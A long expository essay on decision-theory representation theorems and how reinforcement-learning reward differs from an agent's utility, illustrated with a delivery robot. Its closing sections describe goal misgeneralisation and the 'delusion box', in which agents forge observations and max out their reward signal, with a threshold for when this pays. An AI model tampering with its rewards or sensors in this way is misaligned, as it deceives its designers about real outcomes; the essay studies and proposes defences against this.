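Savage's theory starts with states of nature and consequences. An *event* is a set of states, such as all those in which the bridge is icy. An *act* is any rule that assigns a consequence to every state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, going for a stroll without an umbrella is the act that leads to a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable stroll if it doesn't. The agent ranks acts, and the set-up includes no probabilities.

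The probabilities come from bets. Suppose the robot can choose between a ticket that pays $100 if the bridge is safe and one that pays $100 if it is icy. If it prefers the first ticket, it presumably thinks the bridge is more likely to be safe than icy. Savage used this idea to define what it means for an agent to consider one event at least as likely as another. It does so if and only if it likes staking a good prize on the first event at least as much as staking the same prize on the second. Under one of his axioms, the choice of prize makes no difference, so a robot that bets on the safe bridge for $100 also does so for $5.

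We can measure the robot's probability that the bridge is safe by comparing the bridge with coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and if the robot is indifferent between tickets on any two of them, it treats them all as equally likely. If it prefers a ticket that wins if the bridge is safe to one that wins on 819 of the sequences, but prefers a ticket that wins on 820 to the bridge ticket, its probability for a safe bridge is between 819/1,024 and 820/1,024, or about 0.80. More tosses narrow the range. One of Savage's axioms does without coins by requiring that the states can be divided into events as unlikely as we like, which is why his theorem needs infinitely many states.

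Once the events have probabilities, acts work like lotteries, and the robot's preferences between acts determine its utilities in much the same way as before. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit.

Some philosophers doubt that preferences can define belief. An agent that is indifferent between all consequences is also indifferent between all bets, but it could surely still think rain more likely than snow. One of Savage's axioms excludes such agents from the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also imagines people who think one event more likely than another but irrationally fail to bet on it, and Savage's definition implies that they don't have this belief.

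### The sure-thing principle

The central axiom is the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts have the same consequences in some event, the agent can ignore that event when it compares them. For example, the robot might have four delivery plans:

| | Customer in | Customer out |
|---|---|---|
| A | fast delivery, box scratched | parcel goes to a neighbour |
| B | slow delivery, box intact | parcel goes to a neighbour |
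| C | fast delivery, box scratched | parcel returns to the depot |
| D | slow delivery, box intact | parcel returns to the depot |

Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a robot's preference between two actions depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ. Suppose actions A and B have the same outcome in one state, and C and D are copies of A and B with that shared outcome replaced by another. If the robot prefers A to B, it must also prefer C to D. This principle is close to the independence axiom, with events in place of known probabilities, and the usual Allais choices violate both. It lets us value the outcome in each state separately and add up the results.

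In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg published a counterexample that concerns beliefs more directly. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball:

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| Bet on black | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | nothing | $100 | $100 |

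Many people prefer a bet on red to one on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", because they know the odds of the bets they choose. Under Savage's definition, the first choice means that they think red is more likely than black, and the second means that they think black is more likely than red. No probability for a black ball fits both choices. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, cite Allais and Ellsberg as evidence that Savage's theory fails to describe people. They think it works better as a standard of rationality or a design principle for artificial intelligence.

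### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The agent has to rank this act even if it is certain that nothing it does could have such effects.

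The acts also include, for each consequence, a *constant act* that leads to that consequence in every state. One of these acts results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

Trajectories make this problem worse. The robot's example has two states and three trajectories, so there are nine acts. The robot can perform only two of them, taking the bridge and taking the road. If it knew whether the bridge was icy without having to look, it could perform two more, crossing only when the bridge is safe or only when it is icy. In each of the other five, the robot crosses an icy bridge without slipping or slips on a bridge that has no ice.

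Taking the road is a constant act here only because the example leaves out everything that could happen on the road. A trajectory normally contains observations that depend on the state, so it can't occur in every state. It also contains the agent's own actions, so an act that leads to "bridge, arrives in one hour" in one state and "road, arrives in three hours" in another would require the robot to choose its route based on a fact it may not know.

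We could use simpler consequences, such as "parcel arrives in one hour", which make sense in more states. But we used whole trajectories so that the robot's utility could depend on how the parcel got there, and simpler consequences would leave that out. We could also treat the impossible acts as thought experiments, which is easier if preferences are judgements rather than dispositions to choose.

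Other repairs are mathematical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Richard Bradley obtained a similar theorem without requiring every act, by adding other structure to the options, and that Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu needed only two constant acts. Gaifman and Liu's paper, *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018), limits this result to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The robot has two suitable acts, taking the road and staying at the depot. If the example included traffic, taking the road would no longer be suitable.

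### Anscombe and Aumann: adding a roulette wheel

Savage's proof is long, mainly because it has to derive numerical probabilities from comparisons between events. In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter derivation. In their version, an act assigns each state a lottery with known odds instead of a single consequence. They compared the states to the results of a horse race and the lotteries to spins of a roulette wheel.

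We can measure a belief directly with a wheel. If the robot is indifferent between a ticket that wins if the bridge is safe and a ticket that wins on 80 per cent of the wheel, it assigns probability 0.8 to the bridge being safe.

The wheel also shortens the proof. We can mix two acts by mixing their lotteries in each state, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms apply to acts. These imply that an act's value is a sum of one term per state, each an expected utility on its own scale. Anscombe and Aumann then add an axiom called *monotonicity*: if one act gives a lottery at least as good as another's in every state, the agent ranks it at least as high. The agent must therefore rank lotteries the same way in every state that matters to it, so the scales can differ only in their zero points and units. The zero points don't affect comparisons between acts, and the units, rescaled to add up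 to one, are the agent's probabilities for the states.

For the robot, let the prize be a delivery in one hour and the alternative a lost parcel. Suppose that raising the chance of the prize by 0.1 if the bridge is safe is worth as much to the robot as raising it by 0.4 if the bridge is icy. The unit for the safe state is then four times as large as the unit for the icy state, and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. (A final axiom excludes agents that are indifferent between everything.)

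This approach works with finitely many states, but the agent has to accept the wheel's odds as its own beliefs. Anscombe and Aumann therefore derive some of the agent's probabilities from others. Their acts also include ones that give the same trajectory in every state, so the problem of the impossible acts remains.

### Jeffrey and Bolker: one set of propositions

Richard Jeffrey took a different approach in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Ethan Bolker provided the representation theorem. They don't separate acts, states and consequences. All of these are *propositions*, such as "the bridge is icy", "the robot takes the road" and "the parcel arrives". Each proposition that the agent considers possible has both a probability P and a desirability V, and the agent prefers one proposition to another if it would rather have that one be true. If A and B can't both be true, then

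V(A or B) = (P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

The desirability of a proposition is therefore an average over the ways it could be true. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose its route, "takes the bridge and arrives" has probability 0.4 and desirability 1, and "takes the bridge and slips" has probability 0.1 and desirability 0. The desirability of "takes the bridge" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which is the expected utility of crossing.

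The theorem's main axiom, *averaging*, requires "A or B" to rank between A and B. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. This person should rank a visit to one or the other between a sure visit to the Museum of Jurassic Technology and a sure visit to the Getty.

Another axiom, *impartiality*, concerns a test for whether two propositions are equally likely. Suppose that A and B are equally good, that C is worse, and that no two of the three can be true together. If the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then A and B have the same probability. If B were more likely than A, it would have more weight when averaged with C, and "B or C" would be better than "A or C". Under the axiom, the result is the same for every such C.

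The test only compares propositions that are equally desirable, and this leaves some freedom in the probabilities. The next table gives two descriptions of an agent that is waiting for a parcel:

| | Probability (1) | Desirability (1) | Probability (2) | Desirability (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Fast or slow | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fast or lost | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
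| Fast, slow or lost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Slow or lost | 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Lost | 0.4 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 |

Both descriptions rank the propositions in the same order and satisfy the averaging formula. But a fast delivery is as likely as a lost parcel in description 1 and three times as likely in description 2. To get description 2 from description 1, we multiply each probability by 1 + V/2 and divide each desirability by the same factor.

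The factor must be positive for every proposition. If desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, every such factor would be negative for some proposition, so the probabilities would be unique. A commenter on the post by Herrmann and colleagues mentions this condition and an alternative, taking as given both the agent's preferences and its judgements about which events are more likely.

Herrmann and colleagues prefer Jeffrey and Bolker's framework to Savage's because an embedded agent, one that is part of the world, should be able to have beliefs about itself, including about what it will do, and shouldn't have to rank things it considers impossible. But the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense. They are also hard to measure with bets, since a robot with a ticket that pays if it takes the road has a new reason to take it. According to the Stanford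 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz reply that these probabilities are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, agrees with them that such beliefs are possible, and uses this as an objection to theorems like Savage's. Savage's theorem gives the robot a probability for ice, but not for "I will take the bridge" or for "the parcel will arrive", which depends on the robot's route. If the robot has beliefs about these too, the theorem doesn't show that those beliefs obey the rules of probability.

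Jeffrey and Bolker's framework is useful for trajectories because it can treat a history as a proposition, which is true of every trajectory that begins with that history. Bolker's theorem also requires that the agent can always divide a proposition into more specific ones. An interaction that never ends meets this requirement because any history can continue in several ways, but a task with three complete trajectories doesn't, unless we add further detail to each trajectory.

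The averaging formula uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so it values actions as evidential decision theory does. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) says that the main weakness in the foundations of causal decision theory had been the lack of an adequate representation theorem, and he sets out to provide one using a theory of conditional belief.

### Utilities on complete worlds

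If agents can have preferences between propositions, they may not need a utility for each complete trajectory. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey and Bolker's framework to argue against *reductive utility*. On this view, a world is a complete physical state of the universe, utility is a function of worlds, and a program can compute this function as accurately as we like.

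One objection to defining utility on complete physical worlds is that agents care about things like beauty, not particles. Such a utility function would have to identify beauty from a description of quarks. In Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, an agent can have preferences about beautiful things directly and never has to consider a complete world. The objection is weaker for utility functions on trajectories, since trajectories consist of actions and observations.

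Demski's other objection does apply to trajectories if they are infinite. Suppose you have a button you can push on any day. Pushing it is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program that computes the utility of a trajectory has to read it one day at a time. If it finds no push in the first million days, it can't yet print anything close to −10, because the push might come the next day. If you never push the button, the program runs forever without giving an answer.

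An agent without a program for the utility of complete trajectories can still evaluate its situation by updating its expected utility. Suppose it believes it will push the button on day 1 with probability 1/4, on day 2 with probability 1/8, and so on, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that it never will. Its expected utility starts at 0. After three days without a push, the probability that it will ever push the button is 1/9, and its expected utility is about −7.8. Pushing the button now is worth 10, so it would push at once.

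A critical review accompanies Demski's post. The reviewer accepts the objection about physics but thinks Jeffrey and Bolker offer only a hint of a solution, because they don't specify what language the propositions are in or how the agent should update desirabilities. The reviewer also doubts that we need utility functions that no program can compute. With some beliefs, even the expected utility may be impossible to compute. For example, if the agent picks a computer program at random and will push the button if and only if the program eventually stops, the probability that the button is ever pushed is the chance that a random program stops, which no algorithm can calculate.

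Utilities like these may also leave the agent without a best policy. If pushing the button on day *n* is worth 10 − 1/*n*, waiting one more day is always better, but never pushing it is worst of all. Demski wants to allow such preferences anyway, so as not to rule out anything people might reasonably want. An agent could settle for a policy whose value is close enough to the upper limit.

### Deriving only the beliefs

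In reinforcement learning, the designer already supplies the rewards, so a theorem only has to derive the beliefs. Sunehag and Hutter do this with *contracts*. A contract gives a reward, which may be negative, for each possible event, and the agent decides whether to accept it. Write (*x*, *y*) for the contract that gives the robot *x* if the bridge is safe and *y* if it is icy. They call a decision maker rational if it meets four conditions:

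- It finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
- It accepts a contract if and only if it would reject the reverse contract, with gains and losses swapped.
- It accepts any sum or positive multiple of contracts that it accepts.
- It accepts a contract that can't lose, and doesn't accept one that is sure to lose.

Sunehag and Hutter prove that there is then exactly one set of probabilities under which the agent accepts every contract with a positive expected reward and rejects every contract with a negative one. With two events, each contract is a point on a plane. The third condition makes the acceptable contracts a wedge with its tip at zero. This wedge and its mirror image together cover the plane, and neither covers it alone. The boundary must therefore be a straight line through zero, and its slope gives the odds. If the robot accepts (1, −3), rejects (1, −5) and finds (1, −4)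 both acceptable and rejectable, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the bridge being safe.

To include actions, Sunehag and Hutter treat each action as leading to a separate environment. An agent that chooses the bridge with one contract over the road with another accepts the difference between the two contracts. This produces one set of probabilities for each action. For a sequence of decisions, the agent chooses a whole policy at the start, and the theorem gives probabilities for future observations conditional on the history and on future actions. These are the beliefs the trajectory model needs, and the derivation doesn't require the same trajectory in every state.

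However, Sunehag and Hutter define learning instead of deriving it. Suppose the robot has just received an ice warning. They take its new decisions to be its old decisions about contracts that pay nothing without a warning. With the sensor described earlier, the robot would have been indifferent to a contract that wins 9 for "warning, no ice" and loses 4 for "warning, ice". Its new probability of ice is therefore 9/13, or about 0.69, the same as under conditionalisation. But an agent that made different decisions after the warning would not fit the definition.

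The third condition also requires that an agent willing to risk 3 to win 1 be willing to risk 3 million to win 1 million. This is reasonable if the rewards already measure everything the agent cares about, but not if they are sums of money.

The agent must have an opinion on every contract, including those unrelated to its task. Cruder beliefs may be enough for a single task. If two pizza companies are equally good and charge the same price, you only need to know which is more likely to deliver on time. Sunehag and Hutter also stress that the probabilities are implicit. The decision maker could be a person, a dog, a computer or a set of rules, and it may reach its decisions without using any probabilities.

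If there are infinitely many possible events, the four conditions allow some strange decision makers, such as one that judges a contract by its long-run average reward over a numbered list of events. This decision maker gives each event a probability of zero, so it doesn't care about any contract that pays out for only finitely many events. Sunehag and Hutter exclude such cases by also requiring that the decision about an infinite contract match the decisions about all sufficiently long finite parts of it. The resulting probabilities add correctly over infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events as well as finite ones, which Savage's axioms don't guarantee.

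### The same choices from different beliefs

Savage's claim that an agent's preferences fix its probabilities assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the event it bets on happens. Otherwise, the agent's bets don't reveal its beliefs. Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. Suppose a man's wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. If a dollar is worth three times as much to him if she lives as it is if she dies, he bets as if her chance of survival were 75 per cent.

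More generally, we can change an agent's probabilities and rescale its utilities in each state to compensate. If the probability of a state changes from *p* to *q*, we multiply every utility in that state by *p*/*q*. The product of probability and utility stays the same, so every act keeps its expected utility. For the robot, we can replace 0.8 and 0.2 with even odds:

| | Bridge safe | Bridge icy | Expected utility |
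|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Utility of taking the bridge | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Utility of taking the road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| New probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Utility of taking the bridge | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Utility of taking the road | 1.12 | 0.28 | 0.7 |

In the new description, the robot thinks there is a 50% chance of ice, but cares four times as much about deliveries on days when the bridge is safe as on other days. It would make the same choice as under the original description from any set of acts, including all the impossible acts in Savage's framework.

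Watching the robot learn doesn't help tell the two descriptions apart either. After an ice warning, the probability of ice is 0.9 in the new description and about 0.69 in the original. The bridge is worth 0.16 and the road 0.364 in the new description, compared with about 0.31 and 0.7 in the original. The ratio of the bridge's value to the road's is the same in both, so the robot takes the road in both.

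The probabilities we derive from someone's choices depend on which prizes we assume have constant utility. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane brought attention to this problem in 1990, after earlier work by Jacques Drèze, Kenneth Arrow and others, and Edi Karni later returned to it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrated it with currencies. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if it is worth 100 yen and winning a dollar if it is worth 200. If a dollar has the same utility in both cases, this person thinks the two exchange rates are equally likely. But the choice is also between 100 yen at the lower rate and 200 yen at the higher one, so if a yen has the same utility in both cases, the person thinks the lower rate is twice as likely.

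Baccelli (2021) explains in *Expected Utility in 3D* that the probabilities in Savage's theorem are unique only among descriptions in which utilities don't depend on the state. Savage's axioms require the agent to rank consequences the same way in every state, but they can't ensure that the units of utility are the same across states, and neither could stricter axioms about preferences between acts. We could therefore describe every agent that satisfies the axioms as having the same beliefs, for instance even odds, and attribute all the differences between agents to their utilities.

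We can't even infer a probability of zero from the robot's choices. If the robot doesn't care how its acts turn out in the event of an earthquake, it may be certain that no earthquake will happen, or it may consider one likely and regard all the consequences as equally good if one happens. We can infer more about the utilities than about the beliefs, because in any state that affects the agent's choices, rescaling preserves the order of the consequences and the ratios of their utility differences.

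Baccelli also describes a less familiar problem, in which probabilities and utilities both depend on the act. The robot might believe that its weight makes the bridge dangerous, so that crossing lowers the chance of safety from 0.8 to 0.5. But it might also enjoy a safe crossing enough to give it a utility of 1.6, so the expected utility of crossing is still 0.8. The trajectory model allows this dependence, because its beliefs are conditional on the action and its utilities apply to trajectories that contain the action.

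### Does the agent really have these beliefs?

One reply treats the constant scale as a convention. If we only want to predict choices between acts, it doesn't matter which description we use, and Savage's is the simplest. But this reply gives up the claim that choices reveal what the agent believes. Baccelli points out that Savage's theorem is supposed to provide a behavioural basis for the probabilities that statisticians use. If a statistician's bets fit any other starting belief equally well, they don't provide that basis.

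We could also look for choices outside Savage's framework. Peter Fishburn proposed preferences between acts conditional on different events. In the original description, the robot is indifferent between "road delivery, given a safe bridge" and "road delivery, given an icy bridge". In the description with even odds, it prefers the first. No choice of route can reveal this preference, but a choice about whether to salt the bridge might. A robot with even odds and state-dependent utilities would give something up to melt the ice on the bridge even if it were going by road. Drèze studied agents who can influence events in this way. But how much the robot would give up also depends on how much it thinks the salt would help, which is another belief.

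A trajectory could include whether the bridge is icy even when the robot doesn't cross it. "Road, with the bridge icy" and "road, with the bridge safe" would then be different trajectories with different utilities, so utility would no longer depend on anything outside the trajectory. But each of these trajectories can occur in only one state, so neither can be the common prize for bets on both states. Adding detail to trajectories can capture more of what the agent cares about, but it makes Savage's way of measuring beliefs harder to apply.

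Evidence other than choices can help. People can say how likely they think something is, and an engineer may find 0.8 stored in the robot's program as the probability that the bridge is safe. Such a finding would be a good reason to prefer the original description, even though the robot's choices fit both. It would also mean that beliefs are more than a summary of preferences.

In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran takes probabilities and utilities as basic and derives preferences from them, rather than the other way around. He starts from the principle that an act is better if it has a better result in every state. His theory doesn't need to recover beliefs from choices, so the rescaled descriptions aren't a problem for it. However, it doesn't determine which probabilities an agent has, so anyone applying it has to find them in another way.

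## Reward in reinforcement learning compared with an agent's own utility

In reinforcement learning, the designer writes down a reward function before the agent makes any choices, so nobody has to work out a utility function from those choices. The agent then learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. A reward function resembles a utility function, and both approaches rank policies by an expected value. But the two expected values can rank policies differently, and a program that learns from reward may not have reward as its goal.

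### The standard problem

Researchers usually state the problem as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of states, actions, a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*), and a probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the environment moves to state *s*′ if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that the rewards and probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

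At each step, the agent observes the state, acts and receives a reward. The return of a trajectory is

G(*τ*) = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *γ* is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The task is to find a policy *π* with the highest expected return,

J(*π*) = Σ *μ*(*τ* | *π*) × G(*τ*)

where *μ*(*τ* | *π*) is the probability of trajectory *τ* in the true environment.

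The agent usually starts out knowing neither *p* nor *r*. Shi (2022), in *Learning from zero*, uses such agents to model consumers who decide how much to spend and save, and points out that they don't know their own tastes. They learn how much they like an option by trying it. Decision theory, by contrast, takes an agent's preferences as given, though the agent can be wrong about almost anything else.

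Many learners estimate an *action value* Q(*s*, *a*), which is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy after that. These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

Q(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × (the expected value of Q(*s*′, *a*′))

where *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is what the policy does there. The learner therefore doesn't have to wait for the end of a trajectory to correct an estimate. After each step, it can move Q(*s*, *a*) part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus its discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose the delivery robot values the bridge at 0.8 and moves its estimate a tenth of the way each time. If it slips, loses the parcel and gets a reward of 0, the estimate falls to 0.72. A second slip lowers it to about 0.65, which is less than the 0.7 it gets from the road.

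### Four differences

| | Reinforcement learning | Beliefs and preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the goal | the designer, who sets the reward function | the agent |
| What has value | rewards at single steps, which add up | whole trajectories |
| Whose probabilities enter the expectation | those of the true environment | the agent's |
| What learning changes | the policy, or estimates of return | beliefs |

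Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases by whose preferences the rewards express. With *subjective goals*, the preferences belong to the agent, which can work out the reward from its own observations. With *objective goals*, they belong to a designer, who sends the agent a reward signal. The designer has a separate stream of observations and may see more than the agent does. For example, the robot observes that it has handed over a parcel, but the firm also hears that the contents were broken. The firm can then give this delivery a reward of 0, even though it looked to the robot like any other. Bowling and colleagues' theorem about when rewards can express preferences covers both cases. In the second case, the designer's preferences must satisfy the axioms, and the theorem implies nothing about what the agent wants.

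Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to the written form of a sentence. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences that the numbers represent. A designer can also choose rewards that don't match the intended preferences. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. A firm that thinks the bridge is the fastest route might add a small reward for reaching it. The robot could then detour to the bridge on days when the road would be better.

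The return is one possible utility function on trajectories, but it fits only some preferences over them.

The difference in probabilities can change how a policy is judged. Suppose the robot still believes with probability 0.8 that the bridge is safe, but the bridge is in fact safe on only half of all days. Crossing then has an expected utility of 0.8 but an expected return of 0.5, so the robot would get a higher expected return by taking the road. A decision theorist can be right to call the crossing rational, and an engineer can also be right to call it a bad policy. The robot can't apply the engineer's standard itself, because it doesn't know the true probability.

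### Ten days on the bridge

The robot now makes a delivery every day, and each day the bridge is safe with probability 0.5, independently of what happened before. The rewards equal the utilities, which are 1 for a fast delivery, 0 for a lost parcel and 0.7 for the road.

An agent with beliefs needs a probability for each possible frequency *q* of safe days, from 0 to 1. A *Beta distribution* is a convenient choice, and its two parameters work like counts of safe and icy crossings. Beta(8, 2) gives *q* a density proportional to *q*⁷(1 − *q*) and a mean of 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. Conditionalising on a safe crossing multiplies the density by *q*, and on a slip by 1 − *q*, so the agent only has to add one to the matching count.

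The robot's belief has a mean of 0.8, so it prefers the bridge. Suppose the firm has it cross on ten days as a trial, and five of the crossings are safe. The belief is now Beta(13, 7), with a mean of 0.65. Crossing is worth 0.65 to the robot and the road is worth 0.7, so it takes the road when the trial ends.

A learner without any beliefs about ice can make the same choice. It keeps the average return from each route, which after the trial is 0.5 for the bridge. If it has also tried the road and averaged 0.7 there, it takes the road. Such a learner is *model-free*, meaning it has no model of how the environment responds to its actions. Nobody could recover a probability of ice from its average of 0.5, because the average would be the same if every parcel sent over the bridge arrived half-ruined, for a reward of 0.5.

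Shi describes the *critic*, the part of the program that estimates returns, as the agent's subjective belief about the world. This is a fair use of "belief", since an estimate of return is a kind of forecast. But the critic forecasts a single number and doesn't estimate which trajectories are likely.

The two robots can also disagree when they have seen the same crossings. After six safe crossings in nine, the first robot's belief has a mean of 14/19, or about 0.74, and it prefers the bridge. The second robot's average is 0.67, and it prefers the road. The first still weighs the eight safe and two icy crossings built into its initial belief. With enough crossings, both estimates would approach the true value of 0.5.

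The two robots differ more if the values change. Suppose the firm insures its parcels after the ten-day trial, so that losing one now has a value of 0.6 instead of 0. The robot with beliefs combines its old probability with the new utility, values the bridge at 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.86, and goes back to it the same day. The averaging robot still values the bridge at 0.5 and has to cross it several more times before it learns that the bridge is now the better route.

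Psychologists use a similar test on animals. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which a rat learns the way to water in a maze and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, they take this as evidence that it has a goal. If it keeps going there, it may only have a habit.

### Exploring the bridge

A robot that always takes the route it currently rates higher may stop learning too soon. Starting from Beta(8, 2), two slips lower the mean to 0.67, and the robot switches to the road. Taking the road gives it no evidence about the bridge, so it never switches back. This does no harm if the bridge is safe half the time, but if it were safe on 90 per cent of days, the robot would lose 0.2 a day forever. The averaging robot is even easier to mislead, because a slip on its first crossing gives the bridge an average of 0.

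The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is for the agent to act at random some of the time. If the robot picks a route by coin toss on one day in ten, it will still cross the bridge on about one day in twenty. When the bridge is safe half the time, each of these crossings loses 0.2 on average, so the robot gives up about 0.01 a day, but it can notice if the bridge improves. Shi emphasises that exploration lets a consumer adapt when the economy changes, but is also the main reason the consumer may never learn to make the best decisions.

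An agent with beliefs can treat exploration as an ordinary decision, without needing randomness, by including its own future beliefs in the problem. A *Bayes-adaptive decision process* does this by making the belief part of the state. For the robot, the state then includes the two counts, and each crossing updates them. The agent plans backwards through these states, just as it would when deciding whether to read an ice sensor.

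Suppose a new robot has the belief Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67, and three days of work left. Taking the road every day is worth 2.1. Crossing today is worth only 0.67 today, but what the robot learns can affect the other two days:

| Today's crossing | Probability | Best plan for the last two days | Value of the last two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.67 | cross; cross again if safe, otherwise take the road | 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 1.525 |
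| Slip | 0.33 | take the road twice | 1.4 |

The total is 0.67 + 0.67 × 1.525 + 0.33 × 1.4 = 2.15, so the robot crosses. With one day left, it would take the road. A robot with the belief Beta(20, 10) has the same mean but takes the road on all three days, because even two safe crossings would raise its mean to only 0.69.

The two approaches use the same formula when the agent's utility is the return. If the agent's beliefs are a weighted mixture of environments, its expected utility for a policy is the average of J(*π*) over those environments, using the agent's weights. The remaining difference is that the engineer judges the policy only in the real environment.

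This solution is rarely practical, since the number of possible beliefs grows quickly with the size of the problem. It also depends on the initial weights, which can keep the agent from ever testing a route it wrongly believes to be dangerous, as with AIXI. Bowling and colleagues report that Sunehag and Hutter, whose work on contracts derived beliefs from decisions, later studied optimistic agents, which explore by acting as though a favourable possibility were true. Sunehag and Hutter showed that maximising expected utility alone can be strictly worse than acting optimistically.

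### Generalising beyond the training data

The robot crossed the same bridge all ten times. In a more varied world, a learner has to act in situations it has never met, and its past rewards may fit several rules about what to do there. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that learned to play a video game and was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

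Bayesian reasoning helps to explain how this can happen. A learner might consider two hypotheses, that the coin brings the reward and that reaching the right-hand end does. Each observation in training is equally probable under both, so conditionalising on it leaves their odds unchanged. If the odds start at three to one in favour of the right-hand end, they are still three to one after a thousand levels. The learner's behaviour when the coin moves therefore depends on the odds it started with.

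A neural network has no explicit list of hypotheses, but its design and training make some rules easier to learn than others. A Bayesian account of generalisation treats this tendency as a prior that gives more probability to the rules the network learns easily. The analogy helps predict which rule the network will follow, but it leaves out that an agent with explicit beliefs would know its evidence doesn't settle which hypothesis is right. If such an agent could move the coin, it might test the hypotheses before relying on either. The program in the video game followed one rule and gave no sign that there was another.

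### The delusion box

Even a learner that knows exactly where its rewards come from might do something its designer didn't want. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal differs from human goals.

In the same year, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studied the problem with an imaginary device called a *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors and can replace any observation with another. The agent programs the box as part of its action. For example, a delivery robot could make its camera show a smiling customer and its reward counter show 1 while the parcel was still at the depot.

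Ring and Orseau give the box to four agents modelled on AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward in its observations | sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | observations that meet a goal | produces those observations, if this is quicker than reaching the goal |
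| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out possible environments | avoids relying on it, because it learns nothing from its own forgeries |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be sure that the box exists to use it. Let *P* be its probability that there is a box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent gets full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore worth more whenever *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*). If the agent expects an average reward of 0.7 without using the box, this threshold is about 0.77. If it expects no reward, the threshold is 0.5.

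Replacing rewards with a utility function on trajectories isn't enough to stop an agent from using the box. The goal-seeking agent has such a function and uses the box anyway. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* explains that this is because a utility function on the agent's whole history of actions and observations still depends only on what the agent can see, and not on what is going on outside.

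The history includes the agent's actions, so a designer could give a low utility to any trajectory in which the agent programs the box. But the designer would have to recognise every action that might distort an observation, including those nobody has thought of. A designer can't penalise actions this way in Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, because its goal depends only on observations.

We could instead let trajectories record the states of the environment. Two trajectories with identical observations can then have different utilities, depending on whether the parcel arrived. The robot has to estimate the true state from what it observes, and forging a picture of a smiling customer doesn't make it any more likely that the parcel was delivered. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends a utility function of this kind, calculated from the agent's model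 of the world. (*Wireheading* means stimulating one's own reward directly.) The agent needs an accurate model, but Hibbard, who wrote the paper, replies that agents without one have simpler problems anyway, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

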